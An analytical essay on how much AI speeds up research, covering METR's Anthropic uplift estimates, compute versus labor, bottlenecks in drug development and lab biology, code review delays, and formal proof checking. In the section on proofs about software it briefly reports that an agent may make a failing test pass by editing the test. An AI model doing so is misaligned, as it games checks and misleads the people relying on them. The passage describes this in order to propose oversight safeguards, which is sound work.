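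Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She warns against picturing it as ten researchers in place of one, since a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

In the first section's terms, Cotra measures the benefit as faster thinking rather than more copies, but the benefit itself seems to come partly from doing more things at once. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If the staff who reported a 12-fold uplift meant 12 times the output, they were describing something closer to a larger team than to faster thinking, and it would count as less than 12 in Cotra's calculation.

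### How much came from extra experiments

The researcher who tries ten ideas instead of one also needs chips to run ten experiments. On 28 November, Karthik Tadepalli argued that METR had given AI credit for something those chips did. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from Greenblatt's formula:

software progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

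If AI multiplies labor by some factor and the price of chips stays constant, the formula implies that a company seeking the most progress for its money should increase experiment compute by the same factor. If both double, progress doubles, with labor accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, applies this split to METR's 80%, which leaves AI with 44% of the total acceleration and extra experiment compute with 36%. The other 20% comes from the factors METR had already set aside.

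METR's confident finding does not rule this out, because METR excluded faster growth in compute for training runs, while Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments. METR expects no shortage of experiment compute in the next year, and Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can afford to buy more. One researcher METR interviewed said that code was no longer a bottleneck, only ideas and compute.

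Anthropic has many more chips than it used to. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for training runs and serving customers as well as experiments. Steady growth in compute cannot by itself explain an acceleration, because compute was already growing during METR's comparison period. Tadepalli's argument holds only if compute for experiments has grown faster than before.

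He infers that it did from what a sensible company would do, and he admits the inference has weak points. Each additional chip may cost more than the last, because Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. By his calculation, AI's share would return to 80% if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than his formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

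The company may also have been slow to move chips to experiments. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, experiment compute must have gone through less than a third of the ideal number of doublings a year after the acceleration began. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because the company is constantly concerned with how to divide up its compute. He also considers whether labor matters more than his formula says. But companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests an exponent for labor below 0.55.

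This is partly a disagreement about credit. Without AI to write the code, there would have been few useful experiments to run on the extra chips, so METR could reasonably count the chips' contribution as an effect of AI, and Tadepalli suggests it may have. How the credit is divided matters more for predictions, because a company that could not get more chips would lose their contribution. For the same reason, Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for regulations that limit research compute.

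His account also changes Cotra's calculation. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute stays on its old path, her square-root rule requires 6.25 times the labor. If experiment compute grows in step with labor, 2.5 times the labor is enough, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The more the chips contributed, the less researchers need to have sped up, which makes their self-reports of a 12-fold speedup look more exaggerated.

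### One measurement, two very different forecasts

A single pair of numbers cannot show whether Anthropic is close to a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration only, that researchers really work 12 times faster, that this alone doubled the pace of progress, and that experiment compute stayed on its old path. Amdahl's law then gives

2 = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

so f is 0.55 and the ceiling, 1/(1 − f), is 2.2. A power law fits the same two numbers equally well, since 12^0.28 is also about 2, but it has no ceiling.

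| Labor uplift | Progress under Amdahl's law | Progress under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 6.9 |

If Amdahl's law holds, Anthropic has already had nearly all the speedup that faster researchers can provide with its present methods and chips. If the power law holds instead, better models would keep speeding up the development of their successors, although each further gain would take a much larger increase in labor. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on more labor continuing to speed up progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which suggests that it will, but this could also be true under Amdahl's law if Anthropic keeps adding chips.

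Errors in the starting numbers matter about as much as the choice of formula. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling is 1.34 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for progress and 3.7 with its high figure of 3. If extra chips provided 36% of the doubling and other factors 20%, as in Tadepalli's division, faster researchers alone made progress 1.44 times as fast, which implies a ceiling of 1.5. If staff overstate their own speedup, the estimated ceiling is too low. For example, if the true labor uplift is 3.5 and it still doubled progress, f is 0.7 and the ceiling is 3.3.

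It may take a while before later measurements can help choose between the formulas. If labor uplift doubled again to 24, the two predictions would differ by only 16%, far less than the spread of METR's present estimates. They would differ clearly at a labor uplift of around 100.

Records of how long each stage of a project takes could give an answer sooner. In the Amdahl version of the example, the steps that AI does not speed up took 45% of a project's time before and would take 91% now. A company could check this by logging when a researcher starts writing an experiment, when the experiment starts running, and when someone acts on the result. If waiting does not now take up most of the time, or if researchers now run fewer or shorter experiments for each improvement, then Amdahl's assumption that the remaining steps take a fixed amount of time is wrong here.

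Monthly figures for experiment compute would help settle Tadepalli's question. If experiment compute rose no faster than it had before the acceleration, AI deserves most of the credit METR gave it. If it rose as fast as labor, both formulas in the table attribute to researchers progress that came from compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs, and it gives a first snapshot of the company's own figures. One snapshot can't show a change over time, so a useful series would have to start before October 2025. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the evidence that METR saw and could not publish, so Anthropic may already have much of the data needed for this test.

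## Biology and medicine, where experiments keep their own time

Biology experiments often have to wait for organisms to grow and reproduce, whereas a developer can shorten an experiment on an AI model by buying faster chips. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and a pup takes about two months to mature, so an experiment that needs two generations of adult mice takes about five months, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, estimates that work with cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years or decades. He still expects AI to make biology advance about ten times faster.

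### One drug from idea to approval

The example below is a pill for a chronic disease. Its stage lengths are round figures close to the usual industry estimates, and real drugs differ by years. The split into three kinds of time is a guess, for illustration only.

| Stage | Years | Thinking | Physical waiting | Rules and paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it | 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
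| Safety tests in animals | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Phase 1 trial, for safety in a few dozen people | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Phase 2 trial, for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Phase 3 trial, for proof of benefit, often in thousands | 3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Review by the regulator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 12.5 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Physical waiting here includes making the molecules, growing cells, finding patients and watching what happens to them. If all the thinking took no time, the drug would arrive after 10.3 years instead of 12.5, a speedup of 1.2. Eliminating only the paperwork would give a slightly larger speedup of 1.3. Doing both would give 1.6, leaving 7.6 years of physical waiting.

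Delays caused by rules are hard to separate from delays caused by biology. For example, a rule may require doctors to wait two weeks before giving volunteers a higher dose because some side effects take that long to appear.

University research has further delays before an experiment starts. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, writes that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics approvals and contracts between universities also take months. He applies Amdahl's law to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those steps 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

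His best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup, which announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. The company did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. So most of the time it saved had been spent waiting in queues and for permissions. But a one-day test can show only effects that appear within a day, so it wouldn't replace a year of watching patients with a chronic disease.

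### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

In *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI, and they put most of that time into more research.

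Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven of them does the same work 1.18 times as fast. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends exactly a quarter of them on it works 1.13 times as fast.

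About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that he expects AI to speed up discovery most in fields that can test ideas on a computer. Scientists in health and the life sciences, where checking can mean a laboratory experiment, reported spending the largest share of their saved time on it.

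The survey relied on self-reports and recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's trial with software developers showed. The answers about bottlenecks are probably more reliable than the estimate of seven hours saved, because a scientist can see a list of untested ideas getting longer. The study did not measure how good those ideas are, and leaving poor ones untested would do no harm.

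A second company's data suggest why the bottleneck moved. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Both belong to the thinking column of the drug table, which was already the shortest.

### Jones's three quantities

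The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI can help a field in which some tasks stay slow. In his model, the answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks (θ, or theta).

Progress in the model is an average of output across all tasks. θ has the same role as ρ in the formula for AI labs. Lower values mean stronger bottlenecks, and −1 corresponds to Amdahl's law.

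In his main example, θ is −1 and a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labor inputs, which roughly matches American and OECD figures. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, a third of the burden would disappear and, by Amdahl's law, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also move the third of its budget that it had spent on those tasks to the remaining ones. That would give another factor of 1.5, making progress 2.25 times as fast.

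Even that is generous to AI, because the non-labor third also pays for microscopes, chemicals and buildings. The table shows Jones's ceilings for different assumptions about what AI takes over.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Rate of progress, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines and other non-labor inputs do now | 1.44 |
| All of what they do now | 2.25 |
| All of that, and 25% of what people do now | 4 |
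| All of that, and 90% of what people do now | 225 |

The last three rows follow from one formula. If people still do a share h of today's human tasks, the ceiling is 1/(⅔h)². A tenfold acceleration requires h to fall below about 0.47, so AI must take over more than half of the human tasks. If it takes over 60%, the machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach that acceleration. If it takes over 80%, about ten times is enough. In this model, taking on more kinds of task therefore matters more than becoming extremely good at a few. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It greatly improved one important task, but drug development as a whole hardly sped up.

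His value for θ comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that θ was negative in all of the hundreds of fields studied and about −1 in the median field. That work compared teams of people, so it is indirect evidence about machines. If θ were −0.5, the ceiling would rise from 2.25 to 3.4.

Jones also quantifies what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. For small improvements, the return equals the machines' share of spending. If that share is a third, machines that are 1% more productive raise the rate of progress by a third of 1%. The return falls as the machines improve, because more of the budget goes to the tasks they can't do.

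The model measures progress per dollar and always lets a laboratory buy more of whatever is scarce. But buying more cell cultures doesn't make them grow faster. The second factor of 1.5 therefore applies to how many drugs a budget produces, and much less to how soon a particular drug is ready. Jones expects the largest multiples in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly only modest ones in drug development.

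### Fewer rounds instead of faster ones

Amodei forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If the list of experiments were fixed, this tenfold speedup would be possible only if waiting took up at most 10% of the time, but in the drug example, physical waiting alone takes up 61%.

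He accepts that experiments take a fixed amount of time, but he thinks better researchers would need fewer of them. Failed drugs show how much time this could save. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. If a company's first drug fails at the end of phase 2 and the company starts again, the failure adds 8.5 years, and patients get a treatment after 21 years. Choosing the right target the first time would save all 8.5 years, while doing the thinking instantly on both attempts would save only 4.2.

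Running tests in parallel also reduces the number of rounds. Suppose only one of 1,000 genes protects cells from a poison, and each test takes two weeks. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 500 rounds on average, or 19 years. A laboratory that can test many genes together in one dish could rule out half of the remaining genes in each round and finish in ten rounds, or 20 weeks. With 1,000 dishes, it would need one round. If an AI system correctly narrowed the list to eight genes, that round would need only eight dishes. But some rounds have to come in order, because a laboratory cannot test a molecule in animals before it has found the molecule.

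Amodei's case for a tenfold speedup rests on the history of a few discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of biology's progress. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many didn't depend on one another, so researchers could have worked on them in parallel. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists found the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

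The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years doing the experiments that showed what the system does in bacteria. A smarter reader in 1990 could have suggested those experiments earlier, but someone would still have had to do them.

Amodei doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold, but he thinks a chain of experiments takes a minimum amount of calendar time, while the number of chains that can run in parallel may be very large. This is the distinction between Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed amount of work, and Gustafson's law, which assumes a fixed amount of time.

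He answers that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If a hospital network enrols 100 patients a month and follows each for a year, a trial of 2,400 patients takes three years and one of 600 takes 18 months. Better drugs can therefore shorten trials, although the year of follow-up remains.

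The Covid vaccines were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. He considers about a year per drug a reasonable expectation for treatments that work very well. But vaccine trials during a pandemic produce results quickly because so many people are catching the disease. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would take much longer, unless researchers find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the illness. Amodei thinks a reliable biological marker might be the most important thing to find in ageing research too. Confirming such a marker from scratch takes decades, but researchers may be able to do it faster with stored samples from people whose later health they already know.

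Simulation would help even more if it could replace experiments altogether, but a cell simulator has to learn from measurements of real cells, and Hall reports that these data are hard to get. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, argues that his forecast depends on much faster experiments and better data, even for work on single cells.

### What AI had done for biology by late 2026

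The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin only when powerful AI exists, so 2026 is too early to judge it. But we can check whether AI already chooses experiments better than people do.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two cases involving Co-Scientist, the company's system for proposing hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Given the problem, Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days, and the first was the team's unpublished answer. Starting with that idea would have saved the team years, but Penadés knew it was right only because his team had already done the experiments.

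In the second case, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This result is encouraging, but five drugs are very little data. If two of the five work and the drugs were divided at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Testing on liver cells in a dish is also an early step, and all three trial phases are still to come.

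A discovery at Anthropic comes closer to Amodei's own example. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. A database search is easy to divide among many copies. But the company's experts don't know what the system does, and finding that out was a large part of why CRISPR took so long.

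Automated laboratories are the most direct attempt to make testing keep up. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, describes one at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the laboratory benches. If a cell culture is ready at midnight on Friday, a robot can start work on it immediately, 57 hours before a person who comes in at nine on Monday. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, raises doubts about how far scientists can trust such laboratories to get experiments right. James Zou of Stanford, who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that so far robots can mostly handle only some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

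In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2026) asked in late November how much AI would speed up biology if regulation or a technical plateau stopped its abilities from growing quickly. He considers systems with roughly today's mix of abilities but more knowledge, speed and reliability, and perhaps extra training in areas such as robotics. He distinguishes tasks that these systems would make 10 or 100 times faster from tasks they would speed up only a little, such as designing novel experiments and understanding concepts. He offers his views tentatively and asks experts for theirs. He is interested partly because research on enhancing human intelligence is itself biology.

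If he is right, today's kind of AI is weakest at the skill that Amodei's argument most depends on. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with a week of designing the experiment, six weeks of growing cells and a week of analysing the data. AI that analyses data 100 times faster and designs experiments 1.2 times faster cuts the project from 80 weeks to about 68. AI that saves no time within a round but designs experiments well enough to need only five rounds cuts the project to 40 weeks.

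Researchers could measure which of these is happening. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that mathematicians can check huge numbers of candidate answers at almost no cost, while each test in biology is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Biologists can therefore test only a small fraction of what AI proposes, and the AI's ranking often decides which ideas get a test. A commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests including two or three low-ranked candidates in every experiment. If they succeed about as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't saving any rounds of experiments.

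## Checking AI-written code and AI-written proofs

Code and mathematical proofs don't require waiting for anything to grow, so much of the delay after an AI system writes them comes from checking. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Companies still rely mostly on people to check code, and their reviews now take longer.

### How much extra code became finished software

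Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured this delay with data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover code from its first draft to its use by customers. A developer submits a batch of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague approves it or asks for revisions. When the changes go live, the team marks the task as resolved in a tracking program such as Jira.

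Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that had not. If code output rose by 50% at the adopting firm and by 20% elsewhere, only the difference would count as an effect of AI. The method assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, and that this has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm that hurries a purchase through may also be reorganising in other ways, and some effects of the reorganisation would then be counted as effects of AI.

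The August version of the paper used data from 718 firms up to March 2026. The November revision covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

| Effect of adopting AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
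| Resolved tasks | No significant change, and at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

So the claim that agents produce more code but no more software was a fair reading of the August version but is now doubtful. The new estimate for resolved tasks is higher than the old data allowed, perhaps because agents became more useful between March and August, or because the set of firms changed. Even so, finished work rose by less than a third as much as lines of code. In August, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had simply become bigger.

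*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a steeper decline, from a 180% gain in commits (saved changes to code) to a 30% gain in releases, the last stage. App marketplaces received moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the work people still do. In the constant-elasticity formula used earlier for AI labs, this corresponds to a ρ of −3. With equal weights, unlimited AI effort would then raise output by only 26%.

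### Reviewers became slower and stricter

Woodruff withdrew his argument for a popular account of AI coding because it did not match the data. According to that account, developers produce more code than anyone can read, reviewers approve it without looking, and the software breaks more often. He had made the argument two days before he wrote about the November revision.

After firms adopted agents, pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approved. The wait for a reviewer to start was 59.9% longer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 22.7% less labor on coding and 43.4% more on review. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

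Amdahl's law assumes that the part of a job nobody speeds up takes as long as before, but here that part, review, became slower. Suppose a change used to take nine hours to write and four to get through review, and AI cuts the writing to six. If review still takes four hours, the change is ready after 10 hours instead of 13, a speedup of 1.3. If review takes 58.5% longer, the change is ready after 12.3 hours and the speedup is only 1.05.

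This is partly because more code arrives and partly because more of it needs revising. Queues also tend to grow faster than the work coming in. In the simplest model of a queue, if a reviewer is busy 60% of the time, a new change waits 1.5 times the length of a review. If 35.7% more changes arrive, the reviewer is busy 81% of the time and the wait nearly triples. The measured increase was much smaller, presumably because firms moved people into reviewing.

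Reviewers probably spent some of the added review time waiting for the author to send a revised version. If they had worked 58.5% longer on each change, with 35.7% more changes to review, firms would have needed more than twice as much review labor, but they used only 43.4% more.

Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and newcomers take a while to learn a large program.

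Woodruff has two reservations. Firms that pay to track their engineers are probably more disciplined than average, and a count of bug reports can miss serious outages. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code. The company then required a senior colleague to approve all such code.

Open-source software also provides some evidence for the popular account. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Developers who worked with agents wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested slightly more.

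### Why AI reviewers haven't removed the queue

A company could also let AI review the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation, and the developers with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to try the tools. Respondents found it more useful to have time and staff for reviewing, get authors to catch problems before submitting, and save reviewers' attention for the most important concerns.

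Agents' code also still needs more repair than people's. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 approved changes by agents with 5,044 approved changes by people in the same open-source projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also supplied 69.6% of the fixes, so agents did much of the extra repair work themselves, though someone may still have had to review it.

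The queue may partly reflect old habits. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, "Writing Code vs. Shipping Code" predicts that better AI will relieve the bottlenecks. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first scenario.

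Woodruff worries about how a manager will use those two numbers. Smaller changes and better tests would speed up review, but so would letting one model approve another's work, and the manager couldn't tell the difference from approval times. Reviews also teach the team how its own program works. An AI reviewer might find every defect without anyone at the company learning about the code, and the company would notice this lack of knowledge only when a person had to make a decision about the code.

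### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes considerably longer. Many problems are easier to check than to solve, because a solver has to rule out wrong answers as well as find the right one.

Checkers can also divide a proof among themselves. Each line has to follow from earlier lines by an accepted rule, so someone checking line 5,000 can take the first 4,999 as given. A hundred people could each check 100 lines of a 10,000-line proof at the same time, and if none of them finds a bad step, the proof is correct. The checking can largely be divided this way even if whoever discovered the proof needed each idea before the next one would occur to them.

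Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, and a small central program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, unless the kernel itself has a fault. This holds however long the proof is and whether or not anyone trusts its author.

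A person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and requires that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it, but forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement. A theorem can also be true but worthless because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Lean would accept the proof in both cases. But reading the statement usually takes much less work than reading the proof, so a formal proof greatly reduces how much people have to check.

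### From an AI system's proof to human understanding

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture went through all the stages within weeks. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about a large body of data, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. The startup had the proof in early November 2026. That month Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

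A faster search would not have brought that understanding much sooner. If, for illustration, the experts needed two weeks to understand the proof after a three-day search, an instant search would have cut the total from 17 days to 14, a speedup of only about 1.2 times. Someone who only needed to know that the theorem was true could have relied on the certificate without waiting for the experts.

People had a larger part in the 3SUM result. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The usual methods take about n² steps, and theorists had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted this in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, published on 5 October 2026, with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof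 and that the two of them had simplified and strengthened it. They could hardly have done that without understanding the proof, so they understood it before publishing it.

A certificate could confirm the exponent, but it would not show why the result matters. Ignoring constant factors, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method halved the work, so the improvement will never be noticeable in practice. The result matters because theorists had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster either. Somebody now has to work out how much of those arguments still holds and which are worth repairing.

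In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Experts did come to understand both proofs above, which partly answers the complaint. Such understanding gets harder to reach if AI produces important proofs faster than experts can study them, because a group cannot divide up understanding as it can divide up checking. A hundred people who each understand one page of a proof may together be certain that it is correct without any of them being able to explain why the theorem is true.

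### Proofs about software

Formal proof could also take over part of code review. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts so long. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

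Each proof establishes only the property in its statement. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a dangerous kind of bug within those limits, but the library could still fail with several threads or larger inputs, or return a wrong answer without crashing. Someone has to decide whether the proven property is the one users need.

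Wang gives an example from chip design of how hard it can be to write down the right property. An engineer asks an AI system to speed up a circuit but "preserve throughput". This could mean one transfer in every clock cycle, a certain average rate when data arrive in bursts, or a limit on delay when the receiver is busy. The system may choose one meaning and use it both to build the circuit and to write the tests. If the engineer meant something else, the circuit can pass every test and still be wrong.

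More checkers don't help much here, because several models may share the misunderstanding. An agent may also make a failing test pass by changing the test. Wang proposes keeping the requirements under the control of someone other than the system that proposes the change, and treating any edit to a test as a new requirement that needs its own approval.

Without a precise specification, it is also harder to divide the checking among reviewers. Suppose one part of a shop's software returns prices in euros and another expects them in cents. Two reviewers who each read one part may find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows both will see that customers will be charged a hundredth of the price. A written rule about units would let the reviewers work separately again, but someone has to realise that the rule is necessary. Wang points out that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much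 a reviewer must read, since a one-line change can affect a whole chip while a long rewrite may change nothing that matters. People who judge an AI developer's conduct have even less of a written standard to check against.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's March 2026 model, in which human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, offers a general account of how much human work remains. Let E be the number of decisions in a task, ν (nu) the share of them that the AI system can't settle without the person, and a the average human effort per decision that goes on checking results, correcting errors and dividing up the job. Then

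human effort = (ν + a) × E

Liang's most distinctive claim is that human effort stays the same at any task size if the system handles the whole task, and otherwise grows in proportion to the task. He states five assumptions and what would follow if each were false.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One instruction can settle many decisions, so effort grows somewhat more slowly than the task |
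| A fixed share of decisions needs a person | If the system gets some decisions partly right, people have less to do at each step, but effort stays proportional |
| Checking requires someone to inspect the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs can keep the effort of checking the same at any size |
| People know what they want at the start | In exploratory work they find out as they go, so they must stay involved |
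| The system doesn't learn during the task | ν can shrink as the task goes on |

Liang thinks the last assumption is the most likely to fail. If a tenth of all decisions need a person, 1,000 decisions need 100 human answers and 2,000 need 200. If the system learns so well that the chance of needing an answer at decision number t is 1/t, 1,000 decisions need about 7.5 answers and 2,000 need about 8.2.

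The autumn's proofs fit the equation but not the conclusions Liang drew from it. A conjecture is a complete specification, and Lean can check a proof of any length, so a long proof takes people no more work than a short one. Liang does expect AI to do well wherever the goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result. But he also expected it to be good at exploiting existing knowledge but "mediocre at pushing the frontier", and within months AI systems had settled long-open problems.

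Liang's term "novelty" may have misled him. In the equation, a decision is novel if the system can't infer what the person wants. Nobody minds which step appears on line 400 of a proof as long as it is valid, so novelty (ν) is close to zero even when the mathematics is entirely new. Liang also argues that more agents can't speed up insight, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem.

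His equation leaves out the effort of understanding a proof, and that effort need not grow with the proof's length either. Mathematicians often grasp a long argument through a few main ideas, and simplifying a proof leaves every later reader with less work.

Company software looks more like the work Liang has in mind. His example is an order to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The order seems complete, but the owner may object to an app that is legally doubtful or fails after six months, and may realise this only on seeing it. Code review is one way companies discover such objections, which may be partly why people still do most of the reviewing.

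Chen and Stratton's results are consistent with Liang's claim that agents reduce human effort without eliminating it. Suppose engineers used to spend three hours coding for every hour of reviewing. With 22.7% less time coding and 43.4% more time reviewing, their total hours fall by 6%. They also finish 13.7% more tasks, so labor per task falls by about 17%.

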